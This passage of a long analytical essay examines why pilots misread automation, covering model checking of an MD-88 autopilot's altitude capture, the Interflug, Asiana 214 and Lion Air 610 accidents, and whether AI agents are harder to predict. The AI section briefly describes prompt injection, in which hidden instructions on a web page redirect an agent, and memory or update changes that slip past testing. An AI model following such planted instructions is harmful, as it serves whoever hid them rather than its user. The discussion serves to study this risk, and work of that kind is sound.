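The simple model's prediction fails when the captain turns the wheel, but the model had been wrong about the setting since the autopilot entered altitude capture mode. Its forecast was still right at that point because the aircraft would have levelled off if the captain had left the controls alone. A pilot could fly for years with this model and never notice the error, because it matters only if he changes the climb in the short interval between the start of the capture and the level-off.

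*An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions* (Rushby, Crow and Palmer, 1999) draws the two descriptions as state machines, diagrams of the conditions a system can be in and the events that move it from one to another. The pilot's machine has three states: holding an altitude, climbing with a capture active, and climbing without one. The autopilot's has four, because an active capture can be either waiting (the setting is armed) or in progress (the autopilot is in altitude capture mode). Turning the vertical speed wheel leaves a waiting capture active but cancels one in progress. The pilot's model merges these two states, so a pilot who relies on it, however carefully, cannot predict which result turning the wheel will have.

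The captain's remark fits this reading. The setting had armed, and then the autopilot had disarmed it. But in the simple model, an armed setting can't turn itself off during a climb, so if the aircraft fails to stop, the natural explanation is that the setting never armed. He may therefore have misunderstood the cause and settled on a remedy, checking that the setting arms, that would not prevent a repetition. His remark is too brief to be sure what he believed.

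The pilot must have decided to turn the wheel before the mode changed. Better monitoring could not have stopped him, because nobody can read a label and change their mind in a tenth of a second. Afterwards, as in the glideslope test, he had to notice something missing. A small window that normally showed the armed setting had gone blank, and he had perhaps a quarter of a minute to see it. Rushby notes that this was the only indication that the climb no longer had a limit.

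### Searching every combination

Palmer's study found this problem because a captain happened to turn a wheel at the wrong moment while researchers were watching. A designer would prefer to find it before anyone flies the aircraft. Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, used model checking, a technique engineers developed for computer chips and communication protocols. The analyst describes both the machine and the user's mental model as sets of states and rules. A program applies every possible event to both, in every order, and checks after each event whether the two still agree. If they don't, it prints the sequence of events that led to the mismatch.

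This works only if the number of states is finite and not too large, so the analyst leaves out whatever isn't needed. Rushby's version of the autopilot leaves out the actual altitude, speed and rate of climb. It keeps only the mode (one of four) and whether the capture setting is armed, and the pilot's model adds one more item, whether he believes a capture is active. There are six events. The pilot can press any of four controls, and the aircraft can get near the target altitude or arrive at it. The two descriptions agree when

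pilot believes a capture is active = (setting is armed) or (autopilot is in altitude capture mode).

The program, Murphi, came from David Dill's group at Stanford University. In 0.24 seconds, on an ordinary computer of the late 1990s, it found a sequence that breaks this condition: the pilot arms the setting, the aircraft nears the target, and the pilot selects vertical speed mode. The same sequence happened in the simulator, except that the captain also used airspeed mode briefly, which made no difference.

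Rushby knew of this incident beforehand, so rediscovering it shows little more than that the method works. His test of a proposed repair is more interesting. Leveson and Palmer (1997), in *Designing automation to reduce operator errors*, had already found the problem by manually searching a model of the same autopilot software for features that tend to cause mistakes, such as indirect mode changes. They suggested keeping the setting armed until the aircraft reaches its altitude. When Rushby made that change and ran the program again, it found a new disagreement that the original logic did not have. In the repaired design, pressing altitude hold turns off the capture setting. If a pilot paused halfway up and then resumed the climb, the aircraft would not stop at the target as the pilot expected.

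Rushby corrected this, and the program found another disagreement. If a pilot arms the setting and later presses the same button to cancel it, the button cancels the capture only if it has not yet begun. Once the capture has begun, the setting goes off but the aircraft continues to level off. He solved this by having the autopilot ignore the button during a capture, and the next search ended without an error. The program had tried all six events in each of the seven states that the combined system could reach, except for the button in the one state where it no longer works, for a total of 41 combinations.

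Leveson and Palmer had warned that their repair might interfere with other things the designers wanted. Even so, their careful manual review of this logic, which had four modes and one setting, missed a consequence of the repair. Designers of a real flight management system have far more interactions to keep track of.

The method can also represent a pilot who forgets. Rushby added an event that flips the pilot's belief about the capture at random, and the program found many errors. He then added a light that is on whenever the setting is armed, and had the pilot check it before every action. The errors that mattered disappeared, because the pilot's belief was now correct each time he used a control. This result depends on the pilot always checking the light, and real pilots don't always check their mode labels.

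A team from NASA's Langley Research Center and the avionics manufacturer Rockwell Collins applied model checking and theorem proving to a simplified model of a regional jet's flight guidance system. According to Rosenkrans, they reported in 2003 that even a partial analysis had found hidden modes, pilot inputs that the system ignored, unintended side effects, missing feedback about the current mode, and surprises in how the system entered and left unusual modes. The team found these problems by examining the logic without any pilots, and they are the same kinds of difficulty that pilots had described in surveys and shown in simulators.

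### What a clean result is worth

The searches are exhaustive, but only for a simplified description. Rushby says he has no idea whether his rules match the real MD-88 autopilot, and that he wanted only to explain the method. His examples have 7 to 14 states. He points out that engineers routinely check computer hardware with tens of millions of states, but the approach has yet to be shown to scale as well to complete cockpits.

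Because Rushby's model leaves out detail, it allows sequences that could not happen in the air, such as an aircraft reaching an altitude before it has come near it. The model's sequences also include all the real ones, so if none of them breaks the agreement condition, no real sequence will either. The impossible sequences cause an occasional false alarm, which the analyst can remove by adding detail. Some surprises do depend on speeds and timing, though. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combines the search with a simulation that represents the passage of time, so that each method makes up for what the other lacks.

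A simulator session tests real pilots, but they can fly only a few of the possible sequences, which the researchers have to choose. Rushby argues that searching a simple model completely usually finds more faults than partially testing the real system. His evidence comes from hardware and communication protocols, which don't involve pilots.

The weakest part of the method is the user's mental model, which the analyst has to assume, as Rushby and colleagues acknowledge. Psychologists can draw out an individual pilot's model, but it would be a poor guide to anyone else's, so Rushby and colleagues use a generic one. It can come from training material, since one purpose of a manual is to give its readers an adequate model, or from a simple requirement, such as that a button should switch something on and off. A plausible model is enough because they aim to find designs that are likely to confuse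 people. If the autopilot departs from what the manual leads a reasonable person to expect, the design or the manual needs attention, whatever any particular pilot believes.

This is a good defence of the errors that the method finds. It doesn't help when the method finds none, because a clean result covers only pilots who hold the assumed model. Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, asked 202 airline pilots to explain five events in which automation had behaved unexpectedly. The share who gave a complete and correct explanation ranged from 19% to 86%, depending on the event. Pilots evidently don't share a single model. An analyst who assumed that pilots understand the system as the manual describes it would have been wrong about four pilots in five on the event that 19% explained correctly. Assuming a cruder model would have led the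 analyst to predict confusion that most pilots don't have about the event that 86% explained correctly.

Even one pilot's model is not fixed. The trainees' trouble with the automatic throttles showed that a pilot can know a fact and fail to use it, which a state machine never does. Rushby acknowledges that the method doesn't address a pilot who fails to recall the right model or has too much else to attend to. The random forgetting in his model is a crude substitute for such lapses. Random forgetting can also represent some surprises that come from wrong information, but only if the analyst thinks to include the item that the pilot might forget. The analyst would have had to include the old cruising altitude to find the missed descent this way.

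Some of the proposed uses don't require guessing at anyone's mental model. An analyst can compare the instruction manual directly with the machine's design, since both are on paper, or compare a pilot's present aircraft with the next one to see what conversion training should cover. Rushby also suggests measuring complexity by the smallest mental model that would predict the system correctly. If that model has too many states for a person to keep track of, the design is too complicated for any pilot. Heymann and Degani's *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces* proposes a formal way to generate the interface and the manual, rather than checking an existing interface against a model of the user. The method concentrates on what information the user needs and leaves the graphics aside.

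All of these methods depend on an accurate description of the machine. Engineers wrote the autopilot's rules, so a correct model of it can exist, and other people can inspect, search and correct that model. The manufacturer of the MD-88 could have looked up why the aircraft flew through 5,000 feet. Such a model can't predict the events of a flight, but it can predict what the automation will do in any given sequence of them. It is less clear that anyone has a comparable model of an AI system that learned its behaviour.

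The captain had his training, a row of labels, and an understanding of altitude capture that had presumably worked on every earlier flight, but he did not have this model of his autopilot. He seems not to have known that once the autopilot starts to level off, changing the rate of climb cancels the capture. Pilots can learn a rule like that in a minute, but they also have to know the others like it and remember the right one during a busy climb.

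## Does "loss of situation awareness" explain the accidents?

The MD-88 captain overshot his altitude by about 500 feet in a simulator. Crews with passengers aboard have misread their automation with far worse results, and they are often said afterwards to have lost situation awareness. How much this explains depends on the details, so this section covers three flights for which investigators had recorded data. One crew recovered their aircraft and the other two crashed.

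### Moscow, 1991: a push that made things worse

On 11 February 1991 an Airbus A310 of Interflug, the former East German airline, was approaching Moscow on autopilot with 109 people aboard. When the plane was at 1,550 feet, the controller told the crew to abandon the landing because another aircraft or vehicle was on the runway. The pilots pressed the go-around buttons, raised the landing gear and, as the controller had instructed, lowered the target altitude from 3,580 feet to 1,640. The autopilot began a standard climb.

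After 41 seconds the captain felt that the nose was too high and pushed the control column forward, believing this would disconnect the autopilot. In go-around mode, only a button could do that. The autopilot stayed engaged and countered his push by moving the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to raise the nose. When the aircraft reached its target altitude, his continued pushing did disconnect the autopilot, but the crew missed that too. They now had manual control of an aircraft with its stabilizer set for a steep climb and its engines at take-off thrust.

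The aircraft climbed almost vertically to 5,580 feet, lost speed, stalled and dived to 1,487 feet. It kept climbing and stalling until it had stalled four times in just over six minutes. The pilots regained control after reducing thrust and unintentionally changing the stabilizer setting. They landed with nobody hurt.

The crew did not know what the autopilot was doing. They thought it was off while it was working against them, and they did not notice when it later went off. Lights and sounds warned the pilots, but they were busy with the controls and did not act on the warnings. The first stall came just over half a minute after the captain's push.

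German investigators found no technical fault. They criticised the crew's teamwork and understanding of the autopilot, and the lead investigator blamed disrupted communication between the machine and the people. Both pilots had flown mostly the Il-18, an older Soviet turboprop. The captain had 730 hours on the A310, a fair amount, but he may never have needed to push against the autopilot in a go-around.

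### San Francisco, 2013: thrust that never came

On 6 July 2013 a Boeing 777 of the Korean carrier Asiana Airlines hit a seawall while approaching San Francisco in good weather. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), the crew had let the aircraft get well above the proper descent path by the time it was five nautical miles from the runway. The pilot flying was training as a 777 captain, and the pilot beside him was on his first flight as an instructor.

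To get down faster, the trainee selected flight level change, a mode that flies to the altitude dialled into the panel. The aircraft was below that altitude, so it started to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which stopped the climb but also switched the automatic throttles to HOLD, a mode in which they do not control airspeed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change.

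At 500 feet the aircraft was close to the right path and had just slowed to the right speed, 137 knots. But the engines were idling, the speed was still dropping, and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet a minute instead of 700, a rate at which it would reach the ground in about 25 seconds. Asiana's procedures required the crew to abandon the landing at this point if the approach was not stable.

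They realized at about 200 feet that they were low and slow. According to preliminary data that FlightGlobal reported the next day, a crew member called for more speed about seven seconds before impact, and the crew tried to climb away about 1.5 seconds before it. A later NTSB presentation, *Operational Factors*, puts the instructor's call of "speed" at 90 feet and 110 knots, too low and slow to climb away. The aircraft hit the seawall in front of the runway, and three of the 307 people aboard died.

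The instruments had shown the airspeed the whole time, and three and then four of the lights beside the runway showed red as the aircraft sank below the path. The aircraft also had a low-speed alert, but its designers had meant it for cruising flight, where there is more height for a recovery.

The trainee could not have answered "What will it do next?" correctly. He told investigators that he thought the automatic throttles were "always working", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Pilot in Asiana crash was 'very concerned' about routine landing*. He would have been right to rely on them in most modes, where the 777's automatic throttles can wake up and add power when the speed gets too low, but they could not do this in HOLD. The NTSB found that if the wake-up function had been available, it would probably have added power about 20 seconds before impact.

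The crew also came close to restoring the speed control by accident. On visual approaches, Asiana pilots had an informal habit of switching off both flight directors, which draw guidance bars on the instruments, and then switching the instructor's back on. With the autopilot off, the automatic throttles would have gone back to holding 137 knots if both flight directors had been off at once, but on this flight they never were. Boeing's 777 manuals for crews did not mention that the throttles behaved this way. According to the pilots' association AOPA, safety board member Robert Sumwalt said that a pilot could have worked out the throttle logic by piecing the documentation together, but that it was not clearly explained anywhere.

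### Java Sea, 2018: a function with no name

Boeing's 737 MAX, introduced in 2017, had a new function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a pilot flew by hand with the flaps up and the wing met the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the stabilizer to lower the nose. The flight manual and crew training did not mention it. Indonesia's accident investigation agency, the KNKT, judged the design and certification of MCAS inadequate (*Aircraft Accident Investigation Report*, 2019).

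On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX left Jakarta with a newly installed sensor whose reading of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air was off by about 21 degrees. As the nose lifted, the captain's control column began to shake, the warning for an approaching stall. His airspeed and altitude readings did not match the first officer's. Within a minute of liftoff, he called for the emergency procedure for unreliable airspeed.

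MCAS could not act while the flaps were extended. Nearly two minutes into the flight, the flaps were fully retracted and the stabilizer moved nose-down for about ten seconds. The captain asked for the flaps again and trimmed the nose back up with the stabilizer switches. About two minutes later the flaps were retracted again, with no discussion on the voice recorder, and MCAS resumed. Over the next five minutes it moved the stabilizer nose-down 21 times, and each time a pilot, usually the captain, moved it back.

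All this time the first officer was talking to air traffic control and looking for the checklist for unreliable airspeed. He twice said he could not find it, and he began reading it three minutes and 40 seconds after the captain first asked for the memorised steps. The movement of the stabilizer called for a different checklist, the one for a runaway stabilizer, which would have had them switch off the electric motor that drives it.

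Then the captain handed over control, with the stabilizer at 5.4 on the cockpit's scale. The table shows the stabilizer's position from that moment on. Lower numbers mean the nose is harder to hold up.

| Seconds after the first officer said "I have control" | Automatic nose-down movement | First officer's nose-up movement | Lowest position recorded | His pull on the column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
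| 6 | 8 seconds | 1 second | 3.4 | |
| 21 | 3 seconds | 1 second, then 4 | 2.9 | 65 pounds |
| 33 | 8 seconds | 2 seconds | 1.3 | 82 pounds |
| 49 | 4 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.3 | 93 pounds |
| 59 | until the recording stopped | none | | |

He answered 24 seconds of nose-down movement with 10 seconds of nose-up. He told the captain that the aircraft was flying down, and the captain, who was arranging altitudes with the controller, replied that it was OK. The aircraft hit the sea about a minute after the handover, and all 189 people aboard died.

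Neither pilot could have answered "Why did it do that?", because their training material did not contain the answer. The captain may have had a partial answer to "What will it do next?". He had presumably noticed that the nose kept going down and that his thumb switch brought it back up, and he kept the aircraft level this way for five minutes. But the KNKT's second-by-second history records no briefing about this when he handed over control. The displays showed warnings about airspeed, altitude and the feel of the controls, but none pointed to MCAS. The alert for a disagreement between the two angle sensors was not available on this aircraft.

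Another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same bad sensor the evening before, and MCAS acted repeatedly on that flight too. Those pilots stopped it by switching off the stabilizer motor, and they landed safely in Jakarta. They had no training on MCAS either, so they did not know why the stabilizer was moving. Afterwards they reported some of the faults, but not that the control column had been shaking or that they had switched off the motor. The next crew did not mention any of the logged problems in their recorded briefing.

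### Going sour

Woods and Sarter call accidents that build up like the one at San Francisco "going sour" accidents, a pattern that Woods and others had first described in operating theatres. An event that looks minor leaves people in a situation they could in principle recover from. Then a series of wrong or missing actions, misjudgements, and miscommunications between people and automation makes the situation steadily worse until it is dangerous.

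Asiana 214 fits this almost step by step. Being too high five miles out is a common problem. The crew's attempt to lose height made the aircraft start to climb, and their response to the climb switched off the speed control. Each action made some sense as a response to what had just happened.

Woods and Sarter think such accidents are rare for two reasons. Skilled crews usually interrupt the sequence, and several other things have to be wrong at once, such as fatigue, poor communication or circumstances that training did not cover. The NTSB found all of these at San Francisco. Woods and Sarter's "escalation principle" is that the more trouble there is in a process, the more information people have to handle to cope with it. A clumsy interface therefore demands the most attention when its users have the least to spare. On the Lion Air flight, the controller issued four headings in about a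 minute while the first officer was trying to read a checklist. The KNKT lists these communications, the multiple alerts and the repeated MCAS activations among the things that made the aircraft harder to control.

Woods and Sarter argue from this pattern that the failure lies in the coordination between crew and machine. Reviewers tend to say either that the people failed or that there was too much automation. In Woods and Sarter's view, both verdicts leave out most of what happened because they treat the crew and the machine as separate. The Interflug case supports them well. The captain's push on the column would have been harmless with the autopilot off, as would the autopilot's climb if he had left the column alone.

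The NTSB's statement of probable cause for the crash of Asiana 214 lists four things the crew did or failed to do, including the trainee's "unintended deactivation of automatic airspeed control". It names the complexity of the system, which Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training described inadequately, as a contributing factor that made a mode error more likely. KQED reported that Asiana accepted that its crew had failed to monitor the speed, but argued that Boeing should have designed the automatic throttles to maintain it, and that US and European regulators had warned the manufacturer about the problem. The parties disagreed only about which parts of the sequence of events to call causes, not about the sequence itself.

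*Behind Human Error*, by Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994), anticipates such arguments. They write that attributing an error to a person or an organisation is a social and psychological process, not an objective, technical one, and they advise treating an error as the start of an investigation. This seems right about verdicts on the cause, but it can be taken too far. Investigators can establish that the throttles were in HOLD, and that the trainee did not expect HOLD to leave the speed uncontrolled, whatever they call the cause.

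Lion Air 610 is a harder case for the claim about coordination. Its trouble began with a faulty part and did not look minor, since the column was shaking before the plane left the ground. "Breakdown in coordination" is also an odd description of a crew's relationship with a function that nobody had told them existed. Woods and Sarter count design, training and certification as part of coordination, but this makes the phrase so broad that it is hard to think of an accident involving automation that it would exclude. For this flight, it is more useful to make the specific criticisms that MCAS could act on a false reading from one sensor, could do so repeatedly, and was left out of the manuals. Boeing responded by changing the software so that MCAS needs both sensors to agree, acts only once in response to a false reading, and is limited enough that the pilots can override it with the column.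 It also revised the manuals and the training.

### Does the phrase rename the outcome?

The best-known criticism of this sort of explanation is Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel's 2004 paper *Human factors and folk models*. Their main example was complacency, the idea that people stop watching automation they trust, but they also criticized situation awareness. They argued that such concepts replace one label with another instead of breaking the problem down into things a researcher could observe. These concepts also cannot be falsified. If a crew flies into a seawall, an investigator concludes that they had lost awareness of their speed, and the evidence for the loss is that they flew into the seawall.

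The diagnosis also depends partly on hindsight. The reviewer knows which of the many indications in the cockpit turned out to matter, so "they lost situation awareness" can simply mean that the crew did not know then what the reviewer knows now. Woods and Sarter suggest using this hindsight to identify going-sour accidents. If reviewers ask why nobody put the available data together, the accident is probably one of these.

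According to the Lion Air investigation, an assessor watched the first officer fly a practice approach in a simulator in 2013. The first officer did not tune the radio beam that leads to the runway, and then he failed to descend when he should have. The assessor put this down to a lack of situational awareness or judgement. That description fits almost anyone who misses a descent for almost any reason, and it gives no indication of what he thought the aircraft was about to do. Another remark on the same check, that he had a problem understanding the sequence of the automatic flight system during a missed approach, would give an instructor something specific to work on. In April 2018, six months before the accident, his record again included advice to improve his situational awareness.

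Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied to the critics in 2008. They argued that researchers can measure situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation, and that these concepts help to predict how well people perform. They also argued that the concepts are distinct from performance. This answers the charge of circularity, because researchers who measure a concept separately from performance can find that it doesn't predict performance.

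Researchers usually measure situation awareness separately from outcomes by stopping a simulation without warning, blanking the displays and asking the pilot questions whose answers the computer already has. They might ask how high the aircraft is, which mode is active or what will happen at the next waypoint. A wrong answer counts as a gap in awareness whether or not anything bad follows, and hindsight can't affect the result because nothing has happened yet. Sarter and Woods did something similar in their simulated flight.

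In 2015 Endsley argued that much of the criticism of her model rests on misunderstandings. For example, people had read her three levels as a strict sequence, in which a pilot perceives everything before interpreting it. In her account, the pilot's goals and expectations also direct what he looks at. She has claimed only that good awareness makes a good result more likely, not that it guarantees one.

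The defenders are right that situation awareness can be measured in a simulator, but the critics are largely right that it explains little in accident reports. Nobody stopped the Asiana approach at 400 feet to ask the trainee what the throttles were doing, so investigators could only infer his awareness at that moment from what he did, what he said at the time and what he told them later. The Asiana investigation avoids this problem because it goes well beyond saying that awareness was lost. The NTSB identifies a specific false belief, that the throttles would control the speed, and offers reasons why three pilots failed to check: they expected the speed to be right, they were busy and tired, and they relied on the automation. Evidence could have contradicted each of these claims. For example, the trainee might have said in his interview that he knew what HOLD meant.

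The word "loss" is also a poor fit for two of these flights, because it implies that the pilots once had the knowledge. The Interflug captain seems never to have known how to disconnect the autopilot in a go-around. The Lion Air pilots had no understanding of MCAS to lose. They noticed almost everything the displays showed and reported a flight control problem to the controller, so their trouble, if it belongs on Endsley's scale at all, was in comprehension. Asiana 214 is the closest to a real loss. All three pilots could read the speed and understood what it meant, but for perhaps half a minute none of them took it in.

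### The sensemaking alternative

Critics of situation awareness need another account of how competent people misread a machine. One candidate is sensemaking, the process of fitting observations to a working explanation of what is going on. Amy Rankin, Rogier Woltjer and Joris Field applied it to cockpits in 2016, in a model they call the crew–aircraft contextual control loop. The crew's current understanding of the situation, called a frame, determines what they look for and expect. As long as events roughly fit the frame, they carry on, sometimes overlooking signs that don't. They are surprised when they realise that the mismatch is too big. They may then adjust the frame quickly, or they may have to question it and build another, which takes longer and feels like confusion.

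The frame model helps explain the order of events on the Lion Air flight. Before the stabilizer first moved, the captain had called for the unreliable airspeed checklist, with good reason, since the two airspeed readings disagreed. When the nose began to drop, he already had an explanation for the aircraft's strange behavior and was waiting for the checklist. The previous evening's crew eventually used the stabilizer switch, but this crew never did. The model doesn't explain why only one crew changed its frame, and two flights are too few to guess from. Like loss of situation awareness, it also risks hindsight bias, because an analyst reconstructs the frame from a voice recorder after the crash.

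In *Models of Automation Surprise*, De Boer and Dekker tried to test this using the same questionnaires from 200 Dutch pilots that produced the estimate of three surprises a year. They compared the sensemaking model with one that Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey published in 2010, which attributes the problem to the individual's attention. In that model, a person who never sees the automation make a mistake comes to trust it too much, gradually checks it less, and then loses situation awareness. Even one mistake by the automation can then reduce trust considerably.

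De Boer and Dekker drew three predictions from each model and compared them with what pilots wrote about their most recent surprise.

| | Attention model predicts | Sensemaking model predicts | What pilots reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the automation afterwards | Marked drop | Not necessarily any drop | 59% no change; 9% in the upper half of the scale for lost trust |
| Who discovered the surprise | An alert or a colleague | The pilot | 89% the pilot; 7% an alert; 5% the other pilot |
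| Main cause | Too much trust, lack of situation awareness | Lack of knowledge about the automation | See below |

Pilots could tick more than one cause for each surprise, and they ticked 315 causes for 180 surprises. They blamed a system malfunction in 63% of the events, wrong manual input in 24% and a lack of system knowledge in 19%. They ticked too much trust 38 times and lack of situation awareness 25 times. De Boer and Dekker concluded that the sensemaking model fitted on all three points.

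The result on trust is the most informative of these, but it doesn't refute the other model. Parasuraman and Manzey described what can happen when automation fails, whereas many of these surprises came from the pilots' own entries. A pilot who realises that he typed the wrong altitude has little reason to trust the automation less, especially after thousands of hours in which it has worked, as most of these pilots had. Some pilots may also have answered months later, after any dip in trust had passed.

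In the survey of Dutch pilots, 89% discovered the surprise themselves, but the question nearly guaranteed that result. It asked about the last time the pilot had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?", and a person who says that has usually just noticed something. In Trippe and Mauro's incident reports, controllers often noticed before the pilots did, while no controller discovered any of the surprises in the Dutch survey. The different ways the cases were sampled explain this contrast more easily than any psychological theory does.

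The evidence on causes is the weakest. Most of the pilots said that the system had malfunctioned, and de Boer and Dekker count this as a lack of understanding. They argue that certified aircraft rarely break, so a pilot who reports a malfunction has probably misunderstood a working system. That is plausible for many of the events and agrees with the earlier surveys. But neither model predicted that malfunction would be the most common answer, and de Boer and Dekker treat it as support for one of them. Some reports of malfunction are also correct, as one from the Lion Air crew would have been, because their sensor had failed.

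De Boer and Dekker's percentages don't all have the same base. They report malfunctions as a share of the 180 events, but too much trust (12%) and lack of situation awareness (8%) as shares of the 315 ticks. As shares of events, those two figures are 21% and 14%. If the 19% for lack of knowledge is also a share of events, pilots blamed too much trust slightly more often than lack of knowledge. Pilots also rated how often each factor plays a part in surprises generally, on a scale from 1 to 6. Lack of knowledge averaged 3.1, too much trust 2.9 and lack of situation awareness 2.6. De Boer and Dekker expected that order, but the differences are small.

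Their statistical tests do not help to choose between the models, because they show only that the answers on trust and discovery were not spread evenly over the available boxes, and nobody had expected an even spread. De Boer and Dekker acknowledge that pilots were reporting on themselves, that volunteers may differ from other pilots, and that people may prefer to remember having solved a problem unaided. Pilots would also find it hard to report a lack of awareness, since they would have to know what they had missed. Dekker was already involved in the dispute, having written the 2004 critique, but that matters less than the design of the test.

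The survey supports only the modest claim that pilots mostly catch ordinary surprises without help and go on trusting the automation afterwards. Few of the events put the aircraft into an undesired state, so they are weak evidence about the rare sequences that end in a crash. The two models are also compatible. The Asiana trainee trusted the throttles too much because he misunderstood them, so he could have reported both causes on a questionnaire.

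A better test would use the Endsley side's measurement to answer the question Dekker's side asks. Researchers could put crews in a simulator, stop the flight before the automation does anything surprising, and record what each pilot thinks the automation is doing and will do next. They could then resume the flight and see whether the crews who recover had watched more closely, had a better explanation, or were quicker to give up a bad one.

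## Are learning, goal-pursuing systems harder to project in principle?

A researcher can freeze an airliner simulator, ask the pilot what the automation will do next, and check the answer, because the automation follows rules that engineers wrote. Nobody has an equivalent set of rules for an AI agent built on a language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text how to continue a passage and that can operate other software by writing commands. If the researcher ran the agent twice from the same moment, it might do something different the second time.

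Four features of these agents could make them harder to project than an autopilot. Their behaviour comes from training, so no short list of rules describes it. Their output may be partly random. Their behaviour also depends on what they have just read, what they have stored and which version of the model is running. Finally, they choose how to pursue a goal.

How much each feature matters depends on whether the supervisor wants to forecast the agent's next steps, the outcome of the job, or the limits on what the agent will do along the way. A company that asks an agent to rebook a customer's flight may not care which web pages the agent opens first, but it does care whether the customer gets a seat, and it needs to be sure that the agent won't cancel anyone else's booking.

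### Behaviour without a rulebook

The part of the MD-88 autopilot that surprised the captain can be described with four modes and one setting. A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers. Training gradually adjusts those numbers to improve the outputs. The final numbers describe the network exactly, and a computer can use them to work out what it will produce from any input. A person can't do that calculation, and nobody knows a short set of rules that would give the same answers.

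Testers can't try every input, so they sort inputs into classes that the system should treat alike and try one from each. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 documented testing practices and argue that this method is unsafe with agents, because requests that seem to belong to one class may lead to different behaviour. In one imagined case, an agent that assigns military units proposes to move a maintenance unit from one support area to another. It also proposes to reassign the unit protecting the main attack an hour before the attack starts. A tester who classes both as "reassignments" and checks only the first will miss the dangerous one.

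Richard and colleagues reasoned from how agents work and ran no experiments. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 problems that require web browsing and file handling, and on 26 customer-service conversations in which the agent can change bookings and issue refunds. They had a language model reword each instruction five times without changing its meaning, as a customer might ask to "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Many models did worse with the reworded instructions, though the newest were generally a little steadier. Most models coped well when the researchers made the software tools fail.

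A pilot who understands altitude capture at 5,000 feet also understands it at 15,000, because the rule works the same way at both. But someone who has watched an agent handle a request phrased one way has less reason to expect the same result when the request is phrased differently.

Training may not be the main reason these systems are hard to predict, though. A system that responds sensibly to almost any request in ordinary language has to handle an enormous variety of cases. If engineers had written its rules by hand, there would be too many for anyone to remember. A network trained for a narrow job, such as keeping a room at a set temperature, might behave so simply that a one-sentence description would be enough to predict it. Part of the difficulty therefore comes from the breadth of what people ask agents to do, and it would remain however the agents were built.

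### Why chance is not the dividing line

A language model writes text one fragment at a time. It calculates a probability for every candidate fragment, and the software around it picks one. A setting called temperature determines how likely the software is to pick a less probable one. At a temperature of zero it always picks the most probable candidate, so the same input should always give the same output.

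In practice it doesn't. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times, at temperature zero wherever the provider let users set it, and the same agent often succeeded on one run and failed on another. They scored its consistency on each task as

(2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds all five times scores 1, and so does one that fails all five times, since either record makes the next run easy to forecast. Four successes out of five give 0.36, and three give 0.04. Consistency was low across all the models, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so.

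Some of this variation may still come from random draws, because users can't set the temperature of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The rest comes from the way computers round numbers. Adding up a long list in a different order can change the last digit, and the order can depend on how many other customers' requests the machine is handling. One different digit can change which of two almost equally likely fragments the model picks, and everything the agent writes afterwards builds on that choice. An operator with full control of the computers could probably remove this variation, but the system would run more slowly.

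An agent that always did the same thing in the same circumstances would still be hard to predict. The automation that surprised airline pilots was repeatable too. The agent's supervisor could run a copy first and watch what it does, but the test would predict the agent's behaviour only if the agent then met exactly the same circumstances. If a web page changed overnight or a customer gave a different answer, the agent would be in a situation that nobody had tested.

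Knowing all the rules may not be enough to predict what will happen, even when the rules are short and involve no chance, as in chess. *Belief and Incompleteness*, a paper from SRI, opens with an imaginary conversation between two chess programs. Both know the rules, so they conclude that they must know whether White can force a win, and that there is no reason to play. The conclusion is absurd because no computer could search through all the possible games.

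Chance doesn't always prevent prediction. A casino can forecast a year's roulette takings quite well, even though it can't forecast the next spin. But chance does limit how accurately a supervisor can forecast a single job. If the supervisor knows only that an agent succeeds at a task four times in five, the best forecast is success every time, and it will be wrong once in five.

### An agent that changes without notice

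Pilots had trouble with indirect mode changes because the system's response to their next input could change without an instruction from them. An agent's memory can similarly change its behavior over days or weeks. Richard and colleagues imagine a system that maintains a picture of activity at sea while naval officers take turns on watch. Each officer inherits the system's observations and inferences, with nothing marking which is which, and this stored information affects what the system does next. The software version is still the one that testers approved, so a procedure that requires new tests only after a declared change won't trigger any. Freezing the memory would keep the system as the testers found it, but the system could no longer carry the picture from one watch to the next.

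The text an agent reads can also redirect it. Richard and colleagues cite research on prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a web page or document and the model follows them as if they came from its user. Two pilots in one cockpit could ask each other what they had entered, but a supervisor may never see the page that redirected the agent, or know that it contained an instruction.

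Updates cause a more familiar problem, like the slightly different software versions that tripped up the 737 pilots. When a provider replaces the model behind an agent, the differences may be much harder to list, because nobody wrote them. The supervisor then can't be sure how much their experience with the old version still applies. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of ways to measure agents, includes the researcher Rath's index for the gradual change he calls agent drift. Two of its twelve dimensions are how similar the agent's answers remain in meaning and whether the agent keeps using its tools in the same order.

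*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) observes that making agents more adaptable might make them less predictable. If a system keeps adjusting to its operator's way of working, even helpfully, the operator may become reluctant to adjust in return, because the system could change again.

### Foreseeing the arrival but not the turns

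The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the remaining feature, choosing the means to a goal, puts an observer in an odd situation. In *Belief in Intelligence*, he imagines forecasting a chess game between Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, and a lesser grandmaster he calls Mr. G. Yudkowsky can't play well enough to tell the two apart by their moves, so in any position he would predict the best move he could find for either player. But he still expects Kasparov to win, and a draw or a loss would count against that belief.

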